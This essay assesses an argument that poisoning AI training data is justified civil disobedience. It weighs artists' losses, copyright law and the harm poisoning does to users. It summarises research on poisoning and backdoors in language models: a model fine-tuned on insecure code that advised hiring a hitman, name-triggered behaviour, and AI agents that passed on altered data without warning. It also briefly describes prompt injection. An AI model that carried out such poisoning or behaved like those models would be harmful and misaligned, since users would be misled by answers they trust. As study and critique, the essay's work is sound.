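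British organisations have published similar figures. IFOW, a research institute that studies the future of work, reports that 39% of novelists said generative AI had reduced their income. In January 2026, five groups representing creators published *Brave New World?*, which found an average loss of £14,000 among photographers, according to a summary by the law firm Wiggin. One of the five, the Association of Photographers, announced a newer survey in the same month. According to its *Brave New World?* (2026) press release, members' income was "down by 142%", with an average loss of £35,000 a year. Income cannot fall by more than 100% without becoming negative, so the percentage is probably the increase in the average loss, since £35,000 is about 142% more than £14,500.

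These surveys are reasonable evidence that many illustrators, photographers and writers have lost work, but weak evidence of how much they have lost. None of the surveys shows what would have happened without AI.

The photographers' association appeals to Article 23 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which recognises a right to work and to fair pay. Few people have taken this to mean that a worker is entitled to keep a particular job when a machine can do it more cheaply. It more plausibly obliges governments to help people who lose their jobs. On that reading, the injustice would lie in how the state treats displaced workers, and a company that sells software would be an odd target. The state permits automation by AI much as it permitted earlier kinds, without having specially approved it.

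### Pressure to use AI at work

Some artists in the survey described pressure to use AI at work, which fits the article's claim that using it now seems non-optional. One recalled a boss saying that employees who wanted a future in the company had to embrace AI, and another described its use as "highly encouraged to the point that it feels mandatory". This pressure was most common among formally employed artists, whose managers thought AI would save time. A third of all respondents said that clients or superiors now expected faster work.

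But about a third of respondents reported encouragement to use AI, about a third reported discouragement and about a third reported neither. Publishers and other clients often forbade it because they worried about copyright, quality or their reputation. One illustrator said that art directors would blacklist anyone they caught using it. Most respondents had evidently managed to refuse, since 85% never used generative AI in their work. Office workers with less control over their tools may find refusal harder, but this survey of artists did not cover them.

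The right at stake is some degree of control over one's own work. This matters to people, especially when they are required to use a tool that conflicts with their ethical beliefs or helps to train their replacement. But employers have always decided which tools their staff use, and requiring a chatbot no more breaches equal liberty than requiring a spreadsheet. The state's part is also small, since it only leaves the decision to employers, as it does most decisions about how to do a job.

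### Creative work without consent

The article gives figures for only one grievance, the alleged "industrial scale theft" that threatens Britain's creative sector. The same charge and both figures, £124.6 billion and 2.4 million jobs, appear in the photographers' press release from eleven weeks earlier. Tanner, Vered and Cadman probably took them from the *Brave New World?* campaign or from news about it.

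Both figures measure the size of the whole sector. DCMS, the British government's culture department, put the sector's contribution to the economy in 2023 at £124.0 billion. Headliner's *Lords committee warns UK government to protect £124bn creative industries* reports that a House of Lords committee also used figures of £124 billion and 2.4 million people when it urged the government to protect creators. None of these bodies forecast that AI would destroy 2.4 million jobs, though a reader of the article could easily think somebody had.

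The sector also includes many businesses that the charge of theft does not concern. Among them are software and computer services companies, 60% of which use AI, according to Davies, so some of the £124.6 billion comes from companies that benefit from AI. The sector grew by 4.6% in 2024, according to DCMS. Davies puts its value that year at nearly £146 billion, although much of the difference from the older figure comes from revised statistics. Neither the sector's size nor its growth shows whether illustrators are doing well or are in danger.

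The complaint about consent is stronger than these figures suggest, because it does not depend on economic loss. Developers have trained models on huge numbers of copyrighted works without asking, and they mostly defend this as lawful rather than deny it. In the *Brave New World?* report, 99% of some 10,000 creators said companies had scraped their work without permission. Most of them could not have been certain, since companies rarely publish what they collect, but many were probably right.

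The right at stake is also easier to name. Copyright protects a creator's income, and many countries also recognise moral rights, such as the right to object when one's work is distorted. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects authors' moral and material interests in what they create. Rawls mentioned denying a minority the right to own property as an obvious injustice, but he meant excluding people from ownership altogether, and a dispute over what copyright covers is less clear-cut. Still, most people understand the idea that someone should ask before taking another person's work, and they can apply it without an economic model.

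### Whether the state has approved the copying

British policy does not fit the premise of state approval well. In December 2024 the government proposed letting AI developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. The creative industries overwhelmingly rejected the plan, according to SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright* (2026). The government no longer preferred the plan when it published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 18 March 2026, four weeks before the Monash article. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) concluded that there was "no current proposal for a specific copyright exception for AI training".

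The government did not stop the copying either. It said in its impact assessment that the evidence was changing too quickly to choose an option. British copyright law also has little effect on training that takes place abroad. In 2025, Getty Images dropped the training claim in its British case against Stability AI because it had no evidence that the training had happened in Britain.

The EU comes closer to approving the practice, since its copyright law has let companies copy works for data mining since 2019 unless the owner has reserved the right to refuse. In Australia, where Tanner, Vered and Cadman work, the government ruled out a similar exception in October 2025. The issue was under debate again a year later, when Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, described growing opposition to an AI copyright proposal there.

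American courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted works without the owners' consent by November 2026 (Williams, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026). The answer depends on fair use, a rule that permits some copying without consent. In June 2025 two judges in California ruled for AI companies, although one of them thought that such copying would often be illegal. IPWatchdog's *Training Data on Trial* (2025) concluded from these cases and an earlier one that training is fair when it uses works as data but not when it replaces them in the market. Both judges, however, limited their rulings to the facts before them, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) points out.

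On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used a competitor's summaries of court cases to train a legal search tool. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, took the ruling to mean that training is never fair use where a market for licences exists or is emerging. That reading is probably too broad, because the court distinguished the search tool from generative AI.

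This uncertainty is a problem for the article's argument, because its second premise concerns "legally sanctioned practices" that produce serious injustice. If training without consent infringes copyright, the law does not sanction it, and artists can go to court. The film-maker Beeban Kidron took this view in her foreword to *Brave New World?*, quoted in The Independent, where she called the works "private property of UK citizens, protected by UK law". If training turns out to be lawful, the state has sanctioned it, but perhaps because judges have decided it treats creators fairly enough.

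Artists can reply that a right is worth little if they cannot afford to enforce it. If the government leaves a freelance illustrator to sue one of the world's richest companies, it has in effect allowed the company to do as it likes. This is a fair complaint about the state, but a more modest one than the complaint against segregation on Montgomery's buses, because the law required that segregation.

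### Ordinary politics and the courts

Rawls thought of civil disobedience as a last resort, but he did not require protesters to try every lawful method first, since people can always speak out again. He thought it was enough if earlier appeals, including other people's, had shown the majority to be "immovable or apathetic". Some philosophers are stricter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joseph Raz thought that citizens of a liberal democracy should normally use the proper legal channels.

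In 2026 those channels were producing some results. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded pirated books, and a court gave final approval in July. Harfield, who writes for a group that represents copyright owners, counted eight new copyright suits over AI in November. The British government had dropped its preferred policy after creators objected. According to Davies, its new plans included a consultation on unauthorised digital copies of people's likenesses and a working group on helping small creative organisations license their work. A Californian law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data.

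Workers had also won some protection through strikes. American screenwriters stopped work for nearly five months in 2023, and their new contract prevented studios from making them use AI to write. Video game performers ended a strike in 2025 with an agreement requiring companies to get their consent before making digital replicas of them. Opponents of data centres had blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects in three months of 2025, and in 2026 American residents voted against data centres in local ballots.

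The Melbourne survey found that 70% of people wanted AI to be regulated, which suggests that the majority is neither immovable nor apathetic. Critics of AI mainly lack a way to turn this public agreement into law, so a protest that alerts the majority to the problem may add little. A government that ignores a large majority arguably gives citizens more reason to disobey, but only if it goes on ignoring them, and several governments were changing their laws.

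The best reply is that all this is too slow. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, sued OpenAI in September 2023. More than three years later, according to the Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), the two sides had only just finished their written arguments on fair use, and the judge had not yet held a hearing. Meanwhile, OpenAI had trained and sold several generations of models. A ruling in 2027 or 2028 would do little for people who have already left their profession, as one costume designer in the artists' survey was preparing to do.

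Lawful channels also work better for some people than for others. Screenwriters have a powerful union, but only 12% of the artists in the survey belonged to a union, and 57% thought AI had weakened their own bargaining position. A freelance illustrator can't strike effectively on her own, and office workers whose employers require them to use AI may have no union and no legal claim. These workers have fewer lawful options to try before a last resort than a bestselling novelist has.

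A developer also cannot simply remove one painter's pictures from a finished model, because what the model learned from them is spread across billions of numbers. Retraining without the pictures is possible but expensive. The Anthropic settlement required the company to destroy the pirated files but not to retrain its models. A regulator can order a company to delete a model, as the US Federal Trade Commission did in 2021, but such orders are rare.

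This is a good argument for acting before the next round of training, but a poor one for poisoning in particular. Poisoning does nothing to existing models and may take months to affect a new one, so it is not obviously faster than a lawsuit. A preliminary court order or a well-timed strike could stop a practice sooner.

### Disobedience against a company

Poisoning damages a company's product, but Tanner, Vered and Cadman also blame the state. Philosophers have accepted private companies as suitable targets of civil disobedience, so this mismatch is no reason to rule poisoning out. Targeting a company even helps answer the common objection that civil disobedience lets a minority override a decision the majority has made democratically. Nobody voted on what OpenAI or Google should train on, so activists who interfere with that choice are not overruling the voters, at least where legislators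 have not decided the matter.

The objection applies again if a parliament has debated the question and permitted training with an opt-out. Activists who then poison data to stop all training are trying to reverse its decision by making that permission hard to use. They could still be justified, but they would need to explain why their judgement should override parliament's.

A company also cannot grant everything the activists want. It can pay for licences, honour requests to leave work out of its training data or release a product later, but it cannot provide unemployment benefits, change copyright law or stop its competitors. Damaging a company over grievances it cannot resolve puts pressure on the government only indirectly, through the company's lobbyists, who may ask for harsher laws against poisoning instead.

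Activists might answer that companies respond more readily to costs than to arguments. The political theorist Andrew Sabl, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, sees civil disobedience as a way to change who bears society's burdens by raising costs for opponents, without damaging the basic functions of the state. Sabl's account describes the purpose of poisoning better than Rawls's idea of an appeal to the majority. But it also requires that opponents bear the costs, and poisoning the public web does not ensure that they will.

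### Whether worse models would help

Poisoning can be a poor response to an injustice even when the injustice is real and the state is to blame for it. Electricity use is the clearest example. Making a chatbot less accurate does not switch off a data centre, and it could increase electricity use if developers ran more filters over their data or retrained a damaged model, or if users asked the same question several times. Poisoning would reduce consumption only if it made AI so unreliable or unprofitable that companies built less of it, and nothing activists have done so far comes close to that. People who object to a data centre can oppose its planning application. This deals with the building itself and has often worked.

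It is also unclear that poisoning helps workers whose employers require them to use AI, since poor quality does not always change a manager's mind. One respondent in the artists' survey said every department in the company had found AI much worse at some tasks, but managers "still told" staff to use it. In such a firm, employees would still have to use a worse model and would have more mistakes to correct. A collective agreement like the screenwriters' addresses the requirement directly.

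The case of job losses is less one-sided. If AI makes enough mistakes, some employers will keep people they would otherwise have dismissed, which could be worth something even if it lasted only a year or two. Defenders of civil disobedience sometimes argue that a temporary reprieve is enough to justify it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of tree-hugging, which can delay logging and protect a forest for longer. But unlike a protester who protects a tree by hugging it, a poisoner cannot choose which jobs a worse model will save. An employer may also accept lower quality because the software is cheap. One artist in the survey complained that some of the public do not seem to care how bad AI images look.

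Deepfakes are a better match because cloaking a photograph may prevent them, but the state does not approve of them. The United States, for instance, made it a federal crime in 2025 to publish intimate deepfakes without consent.

### An artist who protects her own work

The response matches the alleged injustice most closely when an artist cloaks her own pictures. Her complaint is that companies take her work without permission, and the cloak makes the work less useful to anyone who takes it. The tool protects her directly for as long as it works, so she does not need to persuade a government or force the company to negotiate. Thomson and Angus defended this sort of case in 2023.

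She also has less need to show that everything else has failed, because the requirement of last resort applies to people who break the law, and she probably does not break it. If cloaking became illegal, she would have a strong case for continuing, particularly if companies had already ignored her request to leave her work out of their training data. The wrong would be specific and easy to understand, and she would be altering only her own property.

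An artist's case is weaker if the tool does more than protect her work. With Nightshade, she tries to spoil a model's pictures of dogs or cars for all its users because its developer took a few of her pictures. The developer may deserve that, but the response is out of proportion to her own loss and needs a further justification, such as the deterrent effect of many artists doing the same. Permission can also be complicated. An illustrator may have sold the rights to a publisher that then licensed the pictures to an AI company. If she had poisoned them, she would be damaging a company that had paid.

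Even cloaking, the remedy that best fits the artists' grievance, addresses only part of it. It can prevent a company from using an artist's pictures against her will, but it cannot bring back clients who have stopped commissioning pictures from anyone. Four-fifths of the artists in the survey believed they were competing with generative AI. An art director who no longer hires an illustrator seldom needs a copy of that illustrator's style and may be content with any competent picture, which a model trained entirely on other people's work can supply.

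## Harm to people who use AI

Office workers whose employers make them use AI would be among the first to receive a poisoned model's worse answers, even though poisoners may say they are acting for those workers. Tanner, Vered and Cadman raise a version of this objection themselves in The Conversation, writing that people increasingly rely on AI systems "irrespective of their quality and effects", so poisoning could add to the harms that poisoners want to resist. They give no figures on how far people trust AI, but recent experiments mostly support their claim.

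### How often people follow wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured overreliance, the acceptance of wrong AI answers, in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

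In the first experiment, 238 people could consult a chatbot and 121 could not. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

The second figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have reached the same wrong answer alone. Accuracy is a better measure. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, which is about 14 percentage points lower than without it. Access also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

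Employees admit to similar behaviour at work. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 66% said they relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. These answers do not show how often people skipped the check or how serious the mistakes were.

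A wrong AI answer does not always leave people worse off than no answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the model had got right, and made no significant difference on the 76 it had got wrong. Even so, participants adopted the model's wrong answers more than half the time.

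Expertise only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%. A hospital would probably stop using a product that was wrong so often, but a poisoned model might be right often enough to earn a doctor's trust and then fail on one subject. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a larger simulation, with 223 healthcare professionals, in which wrong AI advice made people less accurate than they were without advice.

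Doctors may be more careful with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot assisted some consultations but not others. The researchers could hardly distinguish the two groups by the doctors' notes, which suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot. This is good evidence that professionals do not accept whatever a machine tells them. It is less reassuring about a patient who asks a chatbot at home and has no examination to check the answer against.

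### Who suffers first

Tanner, Vered and Cadman's objection poses a dilemma for anyone who wants to make a model worse. Poisoned data that never gets into a model puts little pressure on the company. If it does get in, users receive wrong answers immediately, but the company loses money only when enough of them notice and leave. By then a patient may have followed bad advice, a student may have learned something false for an exam, or a programmer may have copied a faulty function into software whose users have never opened a chatbot.

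Overtrust makes the dilemma worse, because the more people trust a model, the more harm its errors do and the less pressure those errors put on the company. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants followed about 80% of wrong answers and rejected the rest. If users did the same, poisoned answers would mislead four people for every one who might complain, and the people misled would have no reason to cancel their subscriptions.

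One way to avoid the dilemma is for the company to find the damage before it releases the model. It would then have to pay for more checking or another round of training, but its users would not be harmed. Nightshade's makers hoped for something like this when they tried to make training on unlicensed pictures expensive. But a poisoner who hides the poison well enough to get past the company's checks also makes harm to users more likely.

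### Hospitals, banks and government

Poisoned data may also reach systems that the poisoner did not mean to affect. Eric Hal Schwartz, a technology journalist, argued in TechRadar in August 2026 that the AI systems of hospitals, banks and government agencies may be more vulnerable to poisoning than commercial chatbots, because they often learn from narrower data and go through fewer security checks. He imagined a medical assistant that gives excellent advice except about one condition, and banking software that adds a hidden security flaw to every update. Schwartz sympathised with artists' complaints, but concluded that making AI worse "will not somehow make the future better".

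Schwartz cites no study for the claim about smaller systems, and it is only partly convincing. A false document makes up a larger share of a small collection than of a large one, and a hospital has less money for testing than OpenAI does. But a small collection can be harder for outsiders to reach. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* explains that some medical language models were trained on published articles and others on patients' records with the names removed. An activist could not easily add a false record to a hospital's files.

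Activists' poisoned data is more likely to reach a hospital indirectly. Many organisations build their tools on a general-purpose model, so a hospital's tool could inherit errors the model learned from the public web. The hospital might miss these errors if it tests the tool only on its own tasks. An activist who wants to hurt a chatbot company cannot keep the harm from reaching a hospital that uses the company's model.

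### Effects that nobody planned

Training a model on bad data in one subject can affect its answers in others. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers all contained security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, as the researchers expected, but it also gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The original model gave none. When one user complained about her husband, the fine-tuned model suggested that she hire a hitman.

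The harmful answers did not appear when the researchers used the same code but added to each example a request for insecure code, of the kind a teacher might make. They concluded that the model had probably learned the malicious intent that the examples seemed to show, as well as the flaws in the code.

This matters for a project like Poison Fountain, which serves faulty code to crawlers. Its users might expect to make a model worse at programming and instead make it give dangerous personal advice. However, Betley and colleagues trained their model in a separate step, on data in which every example was insecure. Faulty code from the web would be a tiny part of a much larger collection, and much of it would look like honest mistakes.

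Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data sometimes made poison stronger. They told a small language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy gave German answers to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

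Clarke and colleagues suggest that training on the poisoned lists alone mostly links German to the number task, because the name Michael always appears with that task and training cannot separate their effects. The ordinary lists contain the same task without the name or any influence from the German instruction, so in their account, training on both links German to the name.

Clean data had the strongest effect when it closely resembled the poison. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the ordinary number lists with general questions and answers, the German disappeared. But in another experiment, where the poison was answers that cheated on small tasks, mixing in general instructions raised the rate of harmful answers from 6.7% to 9.7%. The poison also needed a consistent trigger, such as the name, which a random assortment of false pages would lack. Still, the result means a developer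 or activist who tests suspicious data on its own may wrongly decide that it is harmless. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, similarly found in small models that poison at two stages of training could work together even if neither had much effect alone.

Bad data can mislead people without changing a model. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested AI agents that find data, analyse it and write up their conclusions. The researchers altered copies of real data sets on five subjects, including hiring discrimination and the safety of driverless cars, and put them where the agents would search. They ran agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 450 times in total. In 49.56% of the runs, the altered data affected the agent's results or conclusions and the agent gave no warning. The agents flagged a problem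 in only 6.0% of runs. One agent claimed that an altered data set came from a preregistered study, and others questioned the genuine data instead.

These results probably show the agents near their worst, because the researchers told them to search a particular set of sources first and chose subjects on which experts often disagree. When the agents had to check where each data set came from, whether its numbers looked plausible and whether it agreed with similar data, they no longer accepted the altered data without warning in any run. But a scientist who did not know to ask for these checks could unknowingly publish a false finding, which would harm the scientist and the people who relied on it, not the company that made the agent.

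None of these researchers tested an activist campaign. Betley's, Clarke's and Sanderson's teams controlled the training data themselves, and Gyevnár and colleagues considered someone who wanted to promote a particular false conclusion, as tobacco companies once did. Their experiments are therefore weak evidence that activists will cause such harm. But they are good evidence that a poisoner cannot reliably predict what a successful poison will do, whereas someone who breaks a threshing machine knows roughly what will stop working.

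### Intended and foreseen harm

Many philosophers think it is worse to harm people deliberately, whether as a goal or as a means to one, than to cause the same harm as an unwanted side effect. This idea is part of the doctrine of double effect. The doctrine also requires proportionality, meaning that the good a person hopes to achieve must be important enough to justify the side effects she foresees.

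A protester who wants a company to lose customers must intend some of them to receive bad answers, but she does not need anyone to believe those answers. A user who notices an error and cancels his subscription helps her cause, while one who takes the wrong dose of a medicine does not. She can therefore fairly say that she intends to annoy users and only foresees that some may come to harm. This makes her very different from someone who wants to injure patients, but it does not excuse her, because the evidence on overtrust gives her good reason to expect that many users will not notice the errors.

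Whether the foreseen harm is proportionate depends largely on what the protester poisons. If an image generator draws a cat when someone asks for a dog, the user loses a few minutes. False information about drug interactions could kill someone, and a campaign for better pay for illustrators would not justify that risk. She could avoid medicine and other dangerous subjects, but Betley and colleagues' results suggest that the damage might spread beyond the subject she chose. Errors about trivial subjects would also put less pressure on the company.

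Poisoning that would do more harm than good if it worked does not become proportionate because the poisoned pages will probably never reach a model. If the chance of success is one in 1,000, the expected benefit of a worse model shrinks by the same factor as the expected harm to its users. A poisoner has a better argument if she expects some benefit even from failure, such as higher checking costs for the company.

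### The comparison with strikes

Strikes also burden people who have no part in the dispute. When train drivers stop work, passengers miss appointments and lose wages, as the drivers know they will. A rule against ever harming third parties would prohibit many strikes as well as poisoning. Defenders of poisoning can reasonably ask why users of AI should have more protection than passengers.

One answer is that passengers know when a strike has stopped the trains. Unions usually announce strikes, so people can take a bus or work from home, and hospitals can arrange emergency cover. Users of a poisoned model have no reason to look for an alternative, because the model still appears to work.

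A strike also withdraws a service, whereas poisoning makes the service harmful. A nurse who secretly switches the labels on medicines may want the same pay rise as one who stops work, but could leave patients worse off than if nobody had treated them. A data strike, which MIT Technology Review describes as inspired by labour strikes, is much closer to stopping work, because the company's model may be worse for lack of data but nobody has planted falsehoods in it.

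Poisoners could try to warn users by announcing their campaign, as the leaders of the imaginary illustrators' union would. This might be enough for pictures, because people can usually see when an image generator has drawn the wrong thing, but it would help much less with text. Chatbots already come with warnings that they make mistakes, and users would not know from another general warning which answers to doubt. A list of the false claims would help users, but the company could use it to remove the poison.

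### Cloaking one's own work

The objection about harm to users hardly applies to people who only protect their own work. A painting cloaked with Glaze still looks to viewers as the artist intended. If the cloak works, the people it hinders are those trying to imitate the artist. Silverer likewise hinders people who make deepfakes. By contrast, a false web page or Wikipedia edit also misleads human readers.

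This is the best reply to the objection, but it has limits. Nightshade can still spoil the results for everyone who uses the model, although those results are pictures and seldom dangerous. A blind person who uses AI to describe images might also get a wrong description of a cloaked picture if the cloak confuses that system too. An artist could prevent this by writing her own description beside the picture.

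The reply therefore defends protective poisoning very well, but it offers almost no defense of damaging poisoning. It also does not support the larger aims in the Monash article, such as preventing mass unemployment.

### Whether visible errors would make people more careful

Tanner, Vered and Cadman assume that poisoning would not lead people to check chatbots' answers. A defender of damaging poisoning could accept that people trust AI too much but argue that poisoning would reduce that trust. If chatbots made more obvious mistakes, people might start checking their answers, and would then be safer from the errors that models make anyway.

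Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, partly tests this. About half of the participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. Tanner, Vered and Cadman are probably too pessimistic, since people can become more careful when they learn about errors and have a reason to care.

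But even these participants followed most of the wrong answers. They solved 45.5% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had no chatbot. They also got immediate feedback on wrong answers, which ordinary users seldom get. In the first experiment, which gave no such feedback, people's confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose. Seven puzzles are too few to show what people would learn over months of using a bad model, so the reply may be stronger in the long run.

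The harm also depends on the kind of error. Gibberish is easy to recognise, so a backdoor that produces it would mislead almost nobody. Users learn nothing from a plausible error in a computer program until the program fails, and even then they may not blame the model. Activists who want to reduce overtrust therefore have a reason to make their poison as obvious as possible, but companies can find obvious poison more easily.

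People can also learn to trust AI too little. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) points out that rejecting correct answers can be as harmful as accepting wrong ones. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, correct chatbot answers raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points, a benefit that people who ignored the chatbot would have missed. Activists could teach people to check answers without damaging any AI system, for example by publishing mistakes that a chatbot already makes.

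### The company's share of the blame

Defenders of poisoning can also point out that AI companies chose to collect data without asking. Dan Angus, a computer scientist and guest on The Conversation's podcast episode *Computer science culture often means anybody's data is fair game*, sees this as part of a bigger ethical problem in his field. If a company copies everything it can find and sells a model it has not checked properly, it deserves much of the blame for the model's errors. It could have paid for data from people who agreed to supply it.

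This is a good answer to the company's complaints but a poor one to a user's, because the company's fault does not cancel the poisoner's. Nightshade has been compared to hot sauce in a stolen lunch. Suppose the lunch's owner knows that the thief sells the food to customers, some of whom have allergies. The thief is to blame for stealing the food and for selling it without knowing what is in it, but the owner still should not add something that could make those customers seriously ill.

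Some users arguably share the blame because they buy a product made from other people's work, such as a business that replaces its illustrators with an image generator. But this hardly applies to a patient whose doctor uses AI without telling him, or to an employee who has to use it to keep her job. A harmed user can at least complain to the AI company or try to sue it, but can't do either to an anonymous poisoner.

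## How the article was received

The article's warning that poisoning could harm users appeared in The Conversation and in reprints, but people who only read about the article might not have seen it. Gadget Review, a consumer technology site, retold the argument in April 2026 without the warning and with far more confidence than Tanner, Vered and Cadman had shown.

### Reprints and summaries

The Conversation lets other publications reprint its articles for free, so a reprint does not mean that the editors agree. Stuff ran the article the day it came out, and the website of the German crime prevention congress ran it a day later under the original headline. The congress website's readers are probably among those most used to thinking of data poisoners as criminals, the view that Tanner, Vered and Cadman wanted to question. SoylentNews, a technology discussion site, posted an excerpt.

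Startup Daily, an Australian business news site, replaced the article's original headline, a question, with a statement. Readers may therefore take the rest of the article as an argument for that statement.

The probably machine-written summary in an online article database describes poisoning as a modern form of civil disobedience that "can compromise frontier AI models". The article does not use the word "frontier", which refers to the most advanced models, and the 250-document study did not test any of those.

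### Gadget Review's version

Freiberger began *People Are Quietly Sabotaging AI Models From the Inside* by suggesting that sabotage was why a reader's ChatGPT session might feel slow. There is no evidence for this, and poisoning affects what a model learns, not how fast it runs. The table compares other parts of the retelling with the text that Stuff republished.

| Subject | Tanner, Vered and Cadman | Freiberger |
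|---|---|---|
| Whether poisoning is justified | It "may constitute ethical civil disobedience", if companies affect citizens' rights with state approval | "justified resistance against AI companies" |
| Link with earlier protests | It "can be viewed as a modern version of these historic actions" | "the new civil rights movement" |
| Principles of justice | It "could align with the principles of justice" | It "becomes ethical when protecting rights that society would universally want defended" |
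| Effect of 250 documents | They "could compromise outputs across AI models of any size" | They "can crash billion-parameter AI models" |
| Terms of service | Interfering with a model would "likely breach" them | An artist is "probably violating" them just by using Glaze |
| Users who trust AI too much | "A significant problem" | Not mentioned |

Freiberger also wrongly credited the University of Chicago team behind Nightshade with the discovery. Anthropic and two British institutes conducted the study, as Mirjalili had told general readers months earlier. eDiscovery Today's *Data Poisoning* (2026), a legal technology blog post from the same month, also named the right institutions and correctly described the result as a backdoor.

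In Gadget Review, Freiberger mistakenly merged a finding about backdoors in language models with one about image generators, and claimed that a few hundred images can cause "model collapse", which is a different effect from either. In the Chicago team's own tests, broadly damaging an image generator took far more images than that. Readers would conclude that one person's contribution makes a measurable difference, which Freiberger also says directly.

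Freiberger also wrote that poisoners resemble earlier protesters in "accepting legal risk". Rawls required protesters to accept the legal consequences, but the Monash article never says that poisoners do, and most poisoners hide.

The retelling kept some caution. Freiberger called the legal position a grey area, admitted that the comparison with Parks was imperfect, and predicted that users would face higher costs and possibly worse answers. But the retelling treats these harms as side effects of a contest between companies and protesters, not as a reason to doubt that poisoning is right. Tanner, Vered and Cadman deserve a little of the blame, because they had already overstated the 250-document study and invited the comparison with Parks. Gadget Review discloses that it uses AI to refine its editorial process, but the page does not show whether AI contributed to the errors.

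### Wilkowski's reply

The fullest direct reply came from Poland in *AI poisoning*, an essay Marcin Wilkowski published on the digital humanities blog hum/dev on 22 October 2026. Wilkowski accepts that people can manipulate AI systems. His opening example is Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath, a cat that Google's AI Overviews described in February as wearing a top hat and speaking Cantonese. But he doubts that such tricks are a form of resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made material online.

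Wilkowski also states the article's argument more firmly than its authors do. He says they give poisoning the character of civil disobedience, leaving out "may" and "in some cases". Like Freiberger, he presents the size of Britain's whole creative workforce as the number of jobs under threat. He describes Parks's protest more accurately than the article does, saying that she refused to give up her seat to a white passenger.

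Wilkowski's first argument is about tools such as Glaze, which protect particular works by artists who know about them and take the trouble to use them. An artist has to choose one form of protection, while an imitator can try several ways around it. He adds that Glaze's makers designed it with Midjourney and Stable Diffusion in mind, and asks whether it would affect newer systems such as GPT or Gemini, which handle both text and images.

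Wilkowski then turns to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, or interferes with what a user sends to it. He writes that taking over other people's applications would hardly belong to the noble tradition of civil protest. It also affects only the targeted user or system, and the company eventually fixes the weakness. Meanwhile, AI tools in general keep improving, which is why Wilkowski considers them a threat to creative workers. An effective attack would therefore have to be universal, making AI useless for at least some of its most critical purposes. He regards corrupting training data as a possible attempt at this, because developers have less control over so much material.

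The evidence on how long image cloaking lasts mostly supports Wilkowski. Lack of awareness is probably not the main obstacle, though, since Zhang and colleagues report that people downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times within five days of its release. Nightshade also does not fit his description of tools that protect single works, because it can spoil a base model's results for everyone.

Wilkowski's passage on prompt injection does not apply to the Monash authors' argument. Wilkowski borrows a definition of AI poisoning that includes exploiting security weaknesses, but theirs covers only training data, and they do not defend hijacking chatbots.

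Tanner, Vered and Cadman could also reply that resistance does not have to change a whole system. Parks kept one seat on one bus for a few minutes, and segregation continued on every other bus in Montgomery. By Wilkowski's standard, her refusal would hardly have counted as resistance until the boycott and the lawsuit followed. But this reply works only for protests that other people hear about, because a picture that nobody knows is cloaked may protect its maker but cannot start a boycott.

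More seriously, Wilkowski's standard favours the kind of poisoning that is hardest to defend. An attack that made AI unreliable for its most critical uses would endanger patients and other users, many of whom would still trust the AI. The artist's cloak is much easier to justify, partly because it has so little effect on the system as a whole. Wilkowski is therefore right that the methods people can use with a clear conscience are unlikely to stop AI, but they can still be worthwhile for the person who uses them.

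A search in early December 2026 found no published response to the article from a philosopher, a lawyer, an AI company or the authors. Short articles for general readers seldom get formal replies, so the lack of responses is not evidence of agreement or indifference.

### The Hacker News thread

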